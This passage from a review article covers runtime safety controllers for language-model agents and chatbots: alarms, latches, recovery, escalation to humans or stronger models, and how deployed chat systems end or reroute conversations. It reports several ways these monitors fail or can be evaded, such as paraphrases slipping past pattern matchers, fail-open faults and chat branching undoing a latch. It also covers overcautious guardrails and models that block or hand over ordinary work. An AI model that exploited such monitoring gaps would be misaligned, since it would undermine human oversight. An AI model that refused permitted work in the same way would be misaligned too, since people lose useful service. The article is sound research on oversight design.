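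Modgil timed the actions of a small model, gpt-5.4-mini, in five debugging runs. The median time between actions was 1.53 seconds, and the longest of the 65 measured gaps was 15.9 seconds. Without new trouble, frustration takes about 88 seconds to fall from its maximum to below the alarm level, so the alarm had practically no chance to clear during such a run. At this pace, a latch that terminated runs would have ended all 20 recorded ones.

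That result doesn't hold for every coding agent. In a correction to the paper, Modgil narrowed the claim to the model, software and session lengths measured. A companion study of larger models in a commercial coding tool found that frustration rose more slowly, and its shorter sessions ended before frustration reached its maximum. The same monitor could therefore end every run in one product and never trigger in another.

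Modgil recommends an alarm that fires only when frustration crosses 0.7 from below, and that can't fire again until frustration has dropped under 0.5. This alarm never fired more than three times in a run, which would help a person who has to read the alarms but not a latch, which trips on the first one. With pauses of one second or less, the alarm fired exactly once in each of the 20 runs, so a latch would have ended them all.

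Updating a score at each step, rather than by elapsed time, keeps pace from affecting it. Modgil also tested a total that rose by 0.9 after an error and fell by 0.1 after any other action, without going below zero. The alarms were identical at every speed. But with those settings, a typical run produced 26 alarms, because most of the agents made errors on far more than a tenth of their actions. Sharma's arousal score, described at the start, also falls by a fixed amount per message, so an angry user can't lower it by waiting before sending the next one.

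Nobody knows which of these alarms a good controller should have acted on. In Modgil's earlier study, three trained annotators marked the points where a human should have stepped in, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance.

### A one-way override in healthcare

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* measures how well the healthcare controller described earlier works. A model reads a simulated case and can answer, ask for clarification, decline or hand over to a human, and the controller can only change that choice to a more cautious one. The controller's risk score uses the model's stated confidence and three sets of text patterns, which are meant to detect contradictions, missing facts and signs of medical danger.

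The test had 320 cases, of which 100 required a hand-over. The table compares five small open models before and after the controller was added. Each model had already been told to look for uncertainty and danger.

| Model | Missed hand-overs (of 100) | Needless hand-overs (of 220) | Utility at 5:1 | Utility at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97 → 16 | 0 → 34 | −0.82 → 0.49 | −2.33 → 0.24 |
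| Llama-3.2-3B | 90 → 16 | 0 → 34 | −0.69 → 0.49 | −2.09 → 0.24 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48 → 12 | 3 → 37 | 0.08 → 0.54 | −0.67 → 0.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46 → 16 | 4 → 38 | 0.11 → 0.46 | −0.61 → 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 → 24 | 4 → 16 | 0.38 → 0.45 | −0.13 → 0.08 |

Utility is the average score per case. A correct decision about whether to hand over earns 1 point, a needless hand-over costs 1, and a missed one costs 5 or 10. For Qwen3-1.7B with the controller at 5:1, this gives

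$$\frac{84+186-34-5\times 16}{320}\approx 0.49$$

The gain was largest for the models that rarely handed over on their own. For Qwen3.5-9B, the controller caught 8 more cases that needed a human and added 12 needless hand-overs, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than twice as bad as a needless hand-over. The gain for this model disappeared when the analysis excluded cases with more than one acceptable action. With a miss counted as 20 times as bad as a needless hand-over, the model's utility with the controller was −0.675, whereas sending every case to a human would have scored −0.375.

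The model's stated confidence was of little use. It averaged between 0.83 and 0.95 and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. A controller that used confidence alone changed nothing, and one that used only the text patterns did at least as well as the full version. A rule to restrict when unsure therefore needs a better measure of uncertainty than the model's stated confidence.

Some models recognised the danger but didn't act on it. In one case, a request to refill a thyroid medicine, new symptoms suggested that the patient's thyroid hormone levels were too high. Gemma-3-4B named the problem and then asked for clarification. The instructions to look for danger reduced the share of necessary hand-overs this model made from 64% to 52%, because it asked more questions instead.

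The controller's patterns were also easy to evade by accident. They matched all 30 test phrases that used the expected wording but none of 30 paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". The controller treats a missed phrase as no sign of trouble, so failing closed offers no protection. The patterns also produced false matches, as when one meant to detect a numb arm matched the letters in "pharmacy, lot number".

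All of these figures measure agreement with labels that one author wrote, not with clinicians' judgment. The 320 cases are also variations on only 32 scenarios.

### When models decide for themselves to hand over

The one-way override had little downside in that test, partly because the models almost never handed over needlessly on their own. Other models often do, and a one-way override can't cancel those handovers.

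DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, compared the points at which eight models hand a decision to a human. The models predicted outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple rule for cases of that kind, for instance 91%. The model then had to act on its prediction or hand over the decision.

The right choice depends on two costs. If a hand-over costs $c_\ell$, a wrong action costs $c_w$ and the prediction is right with probability $p$, then acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_w$. The model should hand over when that exceeds $c_\ell$, which means when

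$$p<1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

An error that costs four times as much as a hand-over gives a threshold of 75%.

With no costs stated, the models' thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. On the fitted line, those last two would hand over more than half the time even when the prediction was certain to be right. GPT-5-mini behaved as though an error were about twice as bad as a hand-over, and Llama 4 Maverick, with a threshold of 92%, as though it were about 12 times as bad. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. For example, GPT-5-nano's was 91%, far above that of the larger GPT-5-mini.

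This matters for any controller that escalates when the model requests help, because replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would restrict many more sessions even if the controller stayed the same.

The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate from how often it handed over once they removed the note. The average estimate ranged from 76% to 97% across models, while average actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average only because underestimates of up to 38 points on some loan decisions offset overestimates of up to 27 points on some decisions about toxic comments.

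They then told the models that an error was four times as bad as a hand-over and counted how often each model made the better choice on that basis.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples of reading the accuracy from the note, working out the expected cost and comparing the two options. The trained model made the right choice every time except in one exact tie, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training. Without the note, it made up an accuracy figure and was right about 84% of the time.

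The training taught the model to do a short calculation with a number it was given. A runtime controller can do that calculation itself, without training and with the same threshold for every model. Getting a trustworthy estimate of $p$ is the difficult part, and the healthcare test suggests that the model's own statement won't provide one.

### What false alarms cost in finished tasks

A guardrail is a detector that can block an agent's plans or actions. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary work guardrails prevent when they raise false alarms. They gave 300 safe tasks to a simulated household robot that used GPT-4o as its planner. Without a guardrail, the robot completed 64.8% of them.

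The last column gives the predicted completion rate, $64.8\%\times(1-f)$, for a guardrail with false alarm rate $f$ per task. This prediction assumes that every false alarm ends its task and that false alarms are equally likely whether or not the robot would have completed the task.

| Guardrail | False alarms | Tasks completed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 3.4% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama Guard, text and image | 11.7% | 57.9% | 57.2% |
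| EMBGuard, text and image | 19.4% | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama Guard, text only | 21.7% | 53.0% | 50.7% |
| EMBGuard, text only | 31.1% | 45.8% | 44.6% |
| RoboSafe | 91.0% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

The prediction is close for every guardrail except RoboSafe, so a designer who knows the false alarm rate of a guardrail that stops the task can roughly estimate the damage before deploying it. The Llama Guard and EMBGuard rows are for versions that check the whole plan once, before the robot moves.

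AgentSpec and RoboSafe both check every action, so they have many chances to raise a false alarm during a task. AgentSpec still had the lowest false-alarm rate in the table because it matches actions against fixed rules. RoboSafe uses safety conditions written by a language model, which were far too sensitive in ordinary situations. RoboSafe also made tasks take more than four times as long.

RoboSafe left only 9% of the tasks uninterrupted, yet the robot completed 11.3%, so it must have finished at least 2.3% of the tasks after a false alarm. Unlike a guardrail that stops the task, RoboSafe can have the robot take a corrective action and carry on.

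## Experiments comparing stopping with steadying and recovery

After an alarm, a controller can end the run, or change what happens next and let the run continue. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) tested ReGuard, a guardrail that lets the run continue. It checks each action that a language-model agent proposes and, if the action looks dangerous, carries out a safer one instead. The agent regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes the check.

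### Replacing a dangerous action

ReGuard has to intervene while recovery is still possible, so it looks beyond the next step. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance between state $s$ and failure, negative once the system has failed. From a starting point $z$, the best that any way of acting $\pi$ can achieve is

$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\ell(s_t)$$

This is the narrowest margin along the best available path. If it is negative, failure is unavoidable. ReGuard learns to estimate this margin for each proposed action, and the recovery policy takes over when the estimate is zero or below.

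In one test, an agent must get a shopping cart under \$50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. In an invented example, the cart holds five \$12 items and five \$4 items, for a total of \$80. The agent can remove three cheap items and still succeed by removing two expensive ones. If it removes a fourth cheap item, the total is \$64 with one removal left, and the lowest total it can reach is \$52. A monitor that looked only one step ahead would not flag that fourth removal.

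ReGuard, a small Llama model trained for this purpose, succeeded with seven of eight carts. Without that training, the same model succeeded with five and GPT-4o with seven. Eight carts are too few to conclude much. The result also doesn't establish what stopping would have done. Cancelling the order would have prevented overspending, but merely freezing the cart before an automatic checkout would not have.

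Pandya and colleagues' driving simulation is more informative. The agent reads a text description of the road and steers left, right or straight ahead. The car never slows down. With ReGuard steering throughout, the car reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8%. With GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, it reached the goal in 39.5%.

ReGuard also had the highest success rate of the guardrails that Pandya and colleagues placed around other Llama models. They compared it with a version of Llama Guard that they had retrained to recognise an imminent crash, and that stopped the run when it detected one. This version had the lowest failure rate, but that means little, because the simulation ended before the crash, whereas a real car would still be on the road and could still crash. The models it guarded reached the goal no more often than the unguarded ones.

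Adding a recovery policy to the retrained Llama Guard hardly helped. One such policy had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it was in control from the start, but it was of little use as a fallback because Llama Guard had learned to predict failure only one step ahead, when it was often too late to avoid. A controller that waits until the last moment to stabilise may therefore do no better than one that terminates.

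However, ReGuard detected only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy could not save the car, and classified the rest as recoverable. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. Their method also needs a simulator that can tell when harm has occurred, which nobody has for conversations with people in distress.

The third experiment is closer to a conversation because the guardrail could only give advice. Another language model played the driver, either as an ordinary driver or as one who followed advice only if it sounded urgent. The guardrail gave advice either at every step or only when its monitor flagged what the driver was about to do.

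| Driver and guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver, no advice | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary driver, advice when the monitor objects | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Ordinary driver, advice at every step | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Urgent-only driver, no advice | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| Urgent-only driver, advice when the monitor objects | 41.6% | 57.1% |
| Urgent-only driver, advice at every step | 53.3% | 46.5% |

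Guardrail advice that stopped whenever the monitor detected no problem did worse than advice that never stopped. Pandya and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it bears on the one-way rule. A latched guardrail would behave like the first kind until its first intervention and like the second kind afterwards, so its results would probably fall somewhere between the two.

This result favours the latch partly because of how the experiment was set up. The guardrail's prompt included the correct steering choice, so extra advice was nearly always good, and even the untrained model got the ordinary driver to the goal in 82.4% of runs by advising at every step. Constant advice also had no downside in this simulation, whereas a chat user who gets fixed safe replies for the rest of the session loses most of what she came for.

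### A deadlock that one message could end

Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, studied agents that got stuck after correctly refusing a request. A group of agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to get a sales meeting with a simulated executive. By the third message, the executive demanded that they follow a link and sign a confidentiality agreement, which their instructions prohibited. The agents declined, and the conversation stalled.

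A detector recognised this deadlock in all 15 runs. In five, the controller then ended the run. In the other ten, it deleted the agents' conversation history, sent one last message and ended the run after the executive answered.

| After the deadlock | Meetings won | Median model calls |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | 0 of 5 | 24 |
| Clear the history and send a fixed message | 5 of 5 | 24 |
| Clear the history and have a model write the message | 5 of 5 | 27 |

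The difference between no successes and five out of five would be unlikely to arise by chance ($p=0.008$), although five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. The design is a bigger problem than chance because it largely determined the outcome. The runs without recovery ended as soon as the detector fired, so they could not succeed afterwards. It isn't known whether the agents would have found a way out with a few more turns.

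The two recovery arms were also in effect the same, because an automatic check rejected all five messages that the model wrote and the controller sent the fixed message instead. Nakatsu and Wang had written that message to satisfy the executive's acceptance rules, which were fixed patterns of words. They acknowledge that the experiment tests whether the system can carry out a known solution, not whether it can find one.

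Deleting the agents' history can't have contributed to these successes. The executive never saw it, the agents didn't write the fixed message that the controller sent after the deletion, and the run ended with the executive's reply.

The experiment illustrates that a stop can come one message too early. It also shows that recovery need not conflict with the one-way rule, since the controller went from normal operation to a fixed message and then stopped, without ever giving control back to the agents. In the conversation about the father's tablets, the equivalent would be sending the emergency number before closing the session.

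The model that wrote the five rejected messages had also reviewed them, in a separate call, and approved four. A fixed text or an exact check is safer than a model's opinion when a steadying reply must contain something specific, such as a phone number. However, the automatic check was stricter than the executive's rules, so some of the rejected messages might have worked.

### Steadying a conversation

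Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, studied conversations in which a chatbot gradually comes to endorse a user's unsupported beliefs. They simulated nine users, each in three 12-turn conversations. The chatbot received grounding prompts at intervals in one conversation, a safety persona once in another, and no intervention in the third. Two models then rated how far the chatbot had confirmed the user's beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

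Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). It differed from the one-time persona by only 0.03 points, with an interval from 0.20 in favour of grounding to 0.18 in favour of the persona. So steadying seems to have worked, but repeating it brought no detectable benefit.

Nobody ended any of the conversations early, so the pilot doesn't show what stopping would have prevented or what would have been lost. Style may also have influenced the judges. Liu and colleagues removed the interventions from the transcripts, but a simple test could still identify the condition from the chatbot's replies 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by guessing. Because the pilot used nine simulated users and automated judges, it is better evidence for further testing than for a particular design.

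In *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, Picano and Niyato (2026) start from the idea that individually harmless replies can together draw a user into dependence. Their system divides a user's relationship with the chatbot into five stages, from using it as a tool (0) to letting it displace human contact (4). The system can't observe the stage directly, so it estimates the probability of each one and updates the estimates after every message. A user can move down the stages as well as up.

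Before each reply, the system considers plans for the next few turns. A plan is a sequence of reply types, such as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or de-escalating. Its safety value is

$$V(\rho)=\min_{\theta}\,\Pr{}_{\theta}(\text{no harmful stage within } L \text{ turns}\mid\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the plan, followed by protective replies for any of the $L$ turns that remain, and $\theta$ ranges over several models of how this user might react. A plan qualifies if $V(\rho)\ge 1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest acceptable risk. Suppose $\delta$ is 5%, and that a plan beginning with a warm reply has a 3% risk under one user model and 7% under another. The plan fails, because the worst case counts. If another plan with the same first reply has a risk of at most 4% under both, the system may still send the warm reply.

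This restriction is fully reversible, since the system recomputes the permitted replies at each turn. A protective reply is always available, as in a controller with a stabilise rung, but the system doesn't have to keep using it once the estimated risk drops. None of the reply types ends the conversation.

In simulation, when protective replies had only a limited effect on the user, planning ahead led to less harm than a filter with memory, at similar usefulness. This is plausible because when a protective reply can't undo much, it is better to avoid needing one. The safety bound holds only if the real user behaves like one of the candidate models. It also can't help a user who is already in trouble. The condition covers the current turn, so no plan can meet it once the probability that she has reached a harmful stage exceeds $\delta$.

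To check plans efficiently, Picano and Niyato assume that one type of reply is the most protective for every user model at every stage. An escalation ladder rests on much the same assumption, that each higher rung is safer than the one below, but this may not be true of the top rung for a user in crisis.

### Gubernaut and the signal that never arrived

Gubernaut, the controller Sharma describes, is designed to keep a model calm under verbal attack and let it return to normal afterwards. Its inhibit state, which works like a mild stabilise rung, begins when arousal builds up over several hostile messages or when a single message is both intense and hostile enough to trigger it at once.

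To test Gubernaut, Sharma had four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3) answer provocative messages with and without it. All four then rated every reply from 1 (calm) to 5 (highly reactive), which gave 16 combinations of writer and judge. The replies with Gubernaut were calmer in 15 of the 16, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. Sharma had set the success criterion in advance at all 16 and reports that the test did not meet it. The average reduction ranged from 1.48 points for Gemini to 0.10 for GPT-5.5, whose replies were already calm without Gubernaut.

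In the recovery test, a simulated user attacked for four turns and then apologised for three. The controller's arousal fell steadily during the apologies, and the median rating of the regulated replies never rose above 2. This pattern appeared with all four models, and Sharma regards it as the clearest evidence for the controller. But the formula lowers arousal by a constant amount at every turn without hostility, so the test mainly confirms that the small appraisal model recognised the apologies.

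Sharma had to correct how Gubernaut returns to normal three times. The first version measured only the intensity of a message, so an emotional apology raised arousal and kept the controller in a guarded state even though the user was trying to make peace. The second version let arousal fall, but the main model's replies stayed defensive, so Sharma added a recovery window, a few turns in which the controller signals to the model that the tension is over. The window then opened during a continuing attack, so in the current version it opens only if the latest message isn't hostile in tone. Sharma acknowledges that an attacker who writes warmly can still get through. A one-way controller can't de-escalate too soon, but it also stays guarded after every apology, as Gubernaut's first version did.

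The most instructive result came from a fault in the test software. In a practice run on development models, the software failed to pass the controller the valence $v$, which measures friendliness or hostility. A message with an intensity of 0.9 and a valence of −0.8 should have produced a provocation $P$ of $0.9\times 0.8=0.72$, but without the valence, $P$ was zero for every message. The immediate trigger also failed because it required a negative valence. As a result, the controller never entered the inhibit state, although it received hostile messages throughout the run.

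The run still passed, and its scores did not show that the part under test had done nothing. Its replies met the calmness criteria because the regulated version differed from the baseline in other ways, including a calm default instruction and a lower temperature, which makes word choice less random.

This was a fail-open error, because the controller treated a missing reading as an absence of hostility. A fail-closed version could have assumed the worst valence, −1, which would have made $P$ equal to the intensity, or moved up a rung whenever the field was empty. Either would have exposed the fault quickly, because the controller would have reacted to ordinary messages too.

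Sharma fixed the fault with one line of code before the main experiment. In the repeat run, the inhibit state engaged on all 42 items that should have triggered it and on none of the 9 neutral items. Counting these engagements tests a controller better than rating the replies does, because a good model can produce acceptable replies without a controller.

The fault also weakens the main result. If a run with an inactive controller can pass, calmer replies don't prove that the controller made them calmer. The main experiment compared the full system with a plain model, so the default instruction and the lower temperature could account for part of the difference. Sharma had planned a comparison with a fixed instruction to stay calm but had not run it when the paper appeared.

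### When the trouble is in the history

A controller that adds a calming instruction leaves the earlier conversation in place, and the model rereads it before every reply. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, found that this rereading can keep a problem going after its original cause has gone. The problem was a chatbot's stance towards its user, which could range from sending her to other people for support to presenting the chatbot as her only support.

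Chen used instructions to induce one of two stances over several turns, then replaced the instructions with a generic prompt and continued both conversations with identical neutral messages. The stances stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. The conversation histories still contained the replies written under the original instructions.

The stance formed early and didn't strengthen after about six turns. Neutral conversation didn't weaken it. When Chen added turns that pushed it in another direction, it shifted and barely rebounded while those turns remained in the history. Removing them restored the earlier stance. A single statement, by contrast, lost about 80% of its influence with each turn.

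A controller that steps down after a few quiet turns could step down too early. The detector's score might fall because the messages had become neutral, even though the chatbot was still as ready to present itself as the user's only friend. The one-way rule works better in this case, and Chen's finding suggests resetting the controller once the turns that caused the trouble are no longer in the model's context.

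It also suggests that a calming instruction will be weaker than removing those turns. Chen draws this conclusion, calling one-off instructions "structurally weak" against the accumulated stance, but did not test a corrective instruction against it. A single instruction did work on a different problem in the same paper, where telling a model not to claim a past cut the share of turns with an invented life story in its reasoning from 39% to 1%. Liu and colleagues' one-time persona also held up over 12 turns. The persona may have prevented a bad history from forming, whereas a controller usually intervenes after one has formed.

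Switching to a more cautious model at the stabilise rung might not help much either if the new model receives the full history. In another of Chen's tests, a generic assistant took over a conversation that already had a dependent tone, and the tone largely persisted.

Removing history creates its own problems. Someone or something has to decide which turns to cut, and after a false alarm the model could lose information that the user needs, such as the doses the woman had listed for her father. The controller must store its current rung and its evidence outside the conversation history, or deleting turns would also release the latch. The user also still remembers the deleted turns, so cutting them resets only the model's side of the relationship.

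Chen's results come from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and mostly from artificial conversations. Human raters agreed well on the extreme stances but hardly at all on those in between, so the experiment provides little evidence about moderate cases, which are probably the most common.

### Handing over for good or for a while

*LEASH* and CARE, the system in *Know When to Escalate*, both switch an agent from a weaker to a stronger model. In *LEASH* the stronger model then stays in control, while CARE can return control to the weaker one. A false alarm in either system wastes money or time but doesn't make the agent less useful, so a one-way handover is much easier to accept than a one-way restriction.

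LEASH sets its threshold with the whole task in mind. If a share $p_q$ of tasks goes to the stronger model at the start and the overall target is $p_{\text{esc}}$, the check during the task should escalate a share

$$p_a=\frac{p_{\text{esc}}-p_q}{1-p_q}$$

of the rest. With a target of 50% and 20% escalated at the start, that is 37.5% of the remaining tasks. LEASH then places the threshold so that the highest uncertainty score lies above it in this share of a set of past tasks.

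On OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, LEASH with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the weaker model completed 73.66% of tasks at \$0.41 per task, compared with 72.90% at about \$0.51 for Claude Opus 5 alone. Across four weaker models, LEASH cost between 69% and 81% as much as using Opus 5 throughout. After the handover, the latch keeps the stronger model in charge, but monitoring continues. Every third step, the weaker model works out what it would do next, and if its internal state resembles those from its past failures, the stronger model has to reconsider its own action with more reasoning.

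CARE's critic outputs a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 that the weaker model can cope. The stronger model takes over when $c$ falls to one threshold and returns control only when $c$ reaches a higher one. The table shows success rates on three sets of robot tasks.

| Test | Weaker model | Stronger model | CARE | CARE's requests to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, 120 tasks | 64.2% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 24.4% |
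| EmbodiedBench, 80 tasks | 40.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 34.4% |
| VLABench, 80 tasks | 71.2% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 33.5% |

On Habitat, CARE beat the stronger model by only one task, so the two were about equal. CARE's advantage there was speed, with a median of 0.80 seconds between actions compared with 4.61 seconds for the stronger model.

Switching back to the weaker model too easily may reduce task success. A competing method that chose a model separately for each request sent 27.4% of its Habitat requests to the stronger model, slightly more than CARE, but succeeded in only 55.8% of tasks, which is worse than the weaker model alone. The methods used different signals to decide when to switch, so the gap can't all be due to how long the stronger model kept control.

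While the stronger model is in control, CARE's critic keeps assessing the actions the weaker model would take, without executing them. A half-open circuit breaker, by contrast, has to risk a real request to find out whether a service has recovered. Like CARE, a chat controller at stabilise could have the main model draft a reply in the background and check it before anyone decided on a reset, though a harmless draft wouldn't show what the user intended.

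The savings from LEASH and CARE don't show which policy is better, because one is a share of the money spent on computer tasks, the other is a share of requests during robot tasks, and the models differed. CARE would become one-way if its designers set the return threshold above 1, which the critic's confidence can't reach. The main comparison in *Know When to Escalate* doesn't include this version, and none of the other results in this section come from running the same restricting controller with and without the one-way rule. Such a test would keep the detector, thresholds and steadying replies the same and change only whether the controller may step down. It would need some sessions in which the calm after an alarm is genuine and others in which the user is feigning it.

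## How deployed chat systems end conversations, and what users lose

Microsoft's Bing Chat ended conversations after a fixed number of turns, without using a detector. In February 2023, after some testers' long conversations had turned strange or hostile, Microsoft limited each chat to 5 turns and each user to 50 turns a day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. A user who reached the chat limit had to start a new topic, which cleared the history. Microsoft raised the limits to 6 and 60 within days and kept raising them over the following months.

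A turn limit ends every conversation that runs long enough, so most of its terminations are probably false ones. Under the one-way controller, the woman asking about her father's tablets lost her chat after the fifth message. A turn limit would have ended it at the same point even if nothing had timed out. But a turn limit doesn't depend on what messages say, so a misread message or a made-up pharmacist can't affect it. The reset also suited the fault Microsoft had described, because if a long history confuses the model, clearing it removes the cause. It did little to stop users who wanted something harmful, since they could ask again in the next chat. The daily limit carried over between chats but expired automatically.

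### When Claude may end a chat

In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, end conversations in its consumer apps. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the main reason was the model's possible welfare. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status and regards the feature as a precaution with few drawbacks in case it does. In tests before release, Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks and showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress with users who sought harmful content. In simulations where it could end such conversations, it tended to do so.

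Claude may end a chat only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. Anthropic tells it not to end the chat if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else, so the final escalation step is unavailable for those users. This agrees with the invented cost model above, in which ending the chat was never the best choice for a person in crisis.

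If Claude can't tell whether an abusive user is also suicidal, it therefore leaves the conversation open, whereas a fail-closed rule would end it. Claude can still refuse harmful requests, so a user who pretends to be at risk gains only more chances to persuade it. But the exclusion also covers users who threaten to hurt someone else, so Claude is told not to close some of the most dangerous conversations.

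Claude itself decides whether to end a conversation, and software outside the model only carries out the decision. This is a weakness if the conversation has already affected the model's judgment. In Chen's experiments, a chatbot's stance persisted once it was in the conversation history, though the models were much smaller than Claude. A separate controller that didn't read its own earlier replies would be less exposed to this problem.

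After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send anything more in it. Other chats on the account are unaffected, and the user can start a new one immediately. The user can also edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch, which Anthropic allows so that people don't lose long conversations. This makes a false termination much less harmful, because the woman could go back to the last message before the chat ended and still have her father's medication chart.

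Branching also makes the latch weak. If a user branches off from a point before Claude's first refusal, the new branch contains none of the failed attempts at redirection, so Claude would presumably have to try redirecting the user again before it could end the chat as a last resort. The user could repeat this as often as they liked.

Claude's ability to end conversations seems hard to trigger. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes the reporter's failed attempt to make Claude end a chat. One person's attempt is weak evidence of how often Claude ends chats in general, though it fits Anthropic's statement that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature.

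### Changing the model and keeping the chat

OpenAI took a different approach, announcing in September 2025 that ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at greater length before it answers. Its main example was conversations showing signs of acute distress. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said later that month that the system routed each message separately and that the switch was temporary. Some paying users objected because they had chosen one model and were getting answers from another.

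Anthropic has also switched users from one model to another. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same month, its classifiers could interrupt a conversation that seemed to concern chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The user could then continue with Sonnet 4, an older model that Anthropic considered less dangerous in this area. Some Claude models of 2026 also fall back to another model when a safeguard triggers. The fallback is one-way if the user must start a new chat to use the original model again, and reversible if the original model can answer the next message.

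OpenAI sent people in distress to a model that reasons more, while Anthropic sent people who might be asking about weapons to one that could help them less. "Stabilise" can therefore require different models for different dangers, and a single risk score wouldn't be enough for a controller to choose between them.

| System | When in doubt | One-way? | How the user could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
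| Bing Chat's limits, 2023 | Makes no judgment, only counts turns | Within a session | Start a new topic, up to the daily limit |
| Claude's ending feature, 2025 | Keeps the chat open | Within one branch | Start a new chat or edit an earlier message |
| ChatGPT's routing, 2025 | Can switch models on signs of distress | No | Keep writing in the same chat |

A false alarm does relatively little harm with routing, since the user still gets an answer, so it makes sense to route at a low level of suspicion. But routing doesn't make a system fail-closed if messages go to the default model whenever the detector crashes.

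### A controller that rewrites replies

In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe Grounded Observer, a controller they have used in small talk, in homes and in a school. One model proposes a reply. A second component, the observer, checks the reply against a set of rules before the user hears it, and can send it back to be rewritten with an explanation of what was wrong.

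Each rule has its own tolerance. Suppose that a reply to a frustrated user needs an empathy score $e$ of at least $\tau = 0.50$. The observer accepts it if

$$\tau - e \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. A reply that scores 0.47 falls short by 0.03. It passes with a tolerance of 0.05, perhaps with advice for the next reply, but the model has to rewrite it if the tolerance is 0.01. A reply that scores 0.21 fails in both cases. Designers can use a tight tolerance for rules against harmful content and a loose one for matters of style.

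The framework can be fail-closed in principle. Ramnauth and colleagues allow the observer to reject a reply and substitute a prepared one when its confidence in its own assessment is too low. They also acknowledge that enforcement "may fail silently" if the system can't reliably detect a user's emotions or the social situation. For example, a rule about frustrated users has no effect if the controller doesn't detect the frustration.

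*More than Chit-Chat* (2024), the team's paper on the small-talk system, describes a softer version. Its rules covered length, tone, level of detail and coherence. In 50 text conversations, the observer let 106 of 250 replies (42.4%) through with advice on how to improve the next one, and made the model rewrite 14 (5.6%). To keep the conversation moving, the system forced rewrites sparingly and partly at random, with at most three attempts, so a reply that clearly broke a rule could still reach the user. That is acceptable for overlong replies, but a controller meant to stop dangerous ones could not work this way.

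The team then put the system into a small table-top robot. Twenty-five volunteers had three conversations with the supervised version and three with the same language model unsupervised. Twenty-one volunteers complained that the unsupervised replies were long-winded or too eager to help, and 23 called the supervised ones relevant or natural. In another test, 100 people online watched five pairs of videos and rated the supervised robot 1.0 to 1.8 points higher on 10-point scales. The unsupervised model had the same starting instructions, so the difference is better evidence for the controller than the Gubernaut comparison, in which the plain model had none. However, the robot was tested on pleasant conversation, with nobody in danger.

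### A week at home

*A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small-Talk Training for ASD* (2025) reports the second deployment. Twenty-five adults with autism practised small talk with the robot at home for about a week. They had 2,114 conversations over 225 sessions and 281 hours, with no researcher in the house.

The observer sent back 65% of the model's first drafts, mostly because they were too long or too detailed. About a third of the rewritten drafts also failed, often because the correction had made them incoherent or too short. Only 1% of replies needed a third rewrite. The base model was GPT-3.5, and a newer model might need less correction.

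A latch, which restricts the rest of the conversation after the first alarm, could not have worked on these signals. If alarms were independent, only about 4% of conversations would have begun with three unrestricted replies. Rewriting limits each alarm's effect to one reply, so the controller can intervene in most replies while the user continues the conversation. Its drawback is that it handles each draft separately, so a long series of bad drafts doesn't by itself end the conversation.

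From their first session to their last, participants went from starting 34% of conversations to starting 64%, and from making eye contact in 24% of turns to 51%. All 25 improved on both measures. The study had no control group, and the team avoids strong claims because participants may have just got used to the robot. Since everyone had the same system, the study also can't show how much of any real improvement came from the observer.

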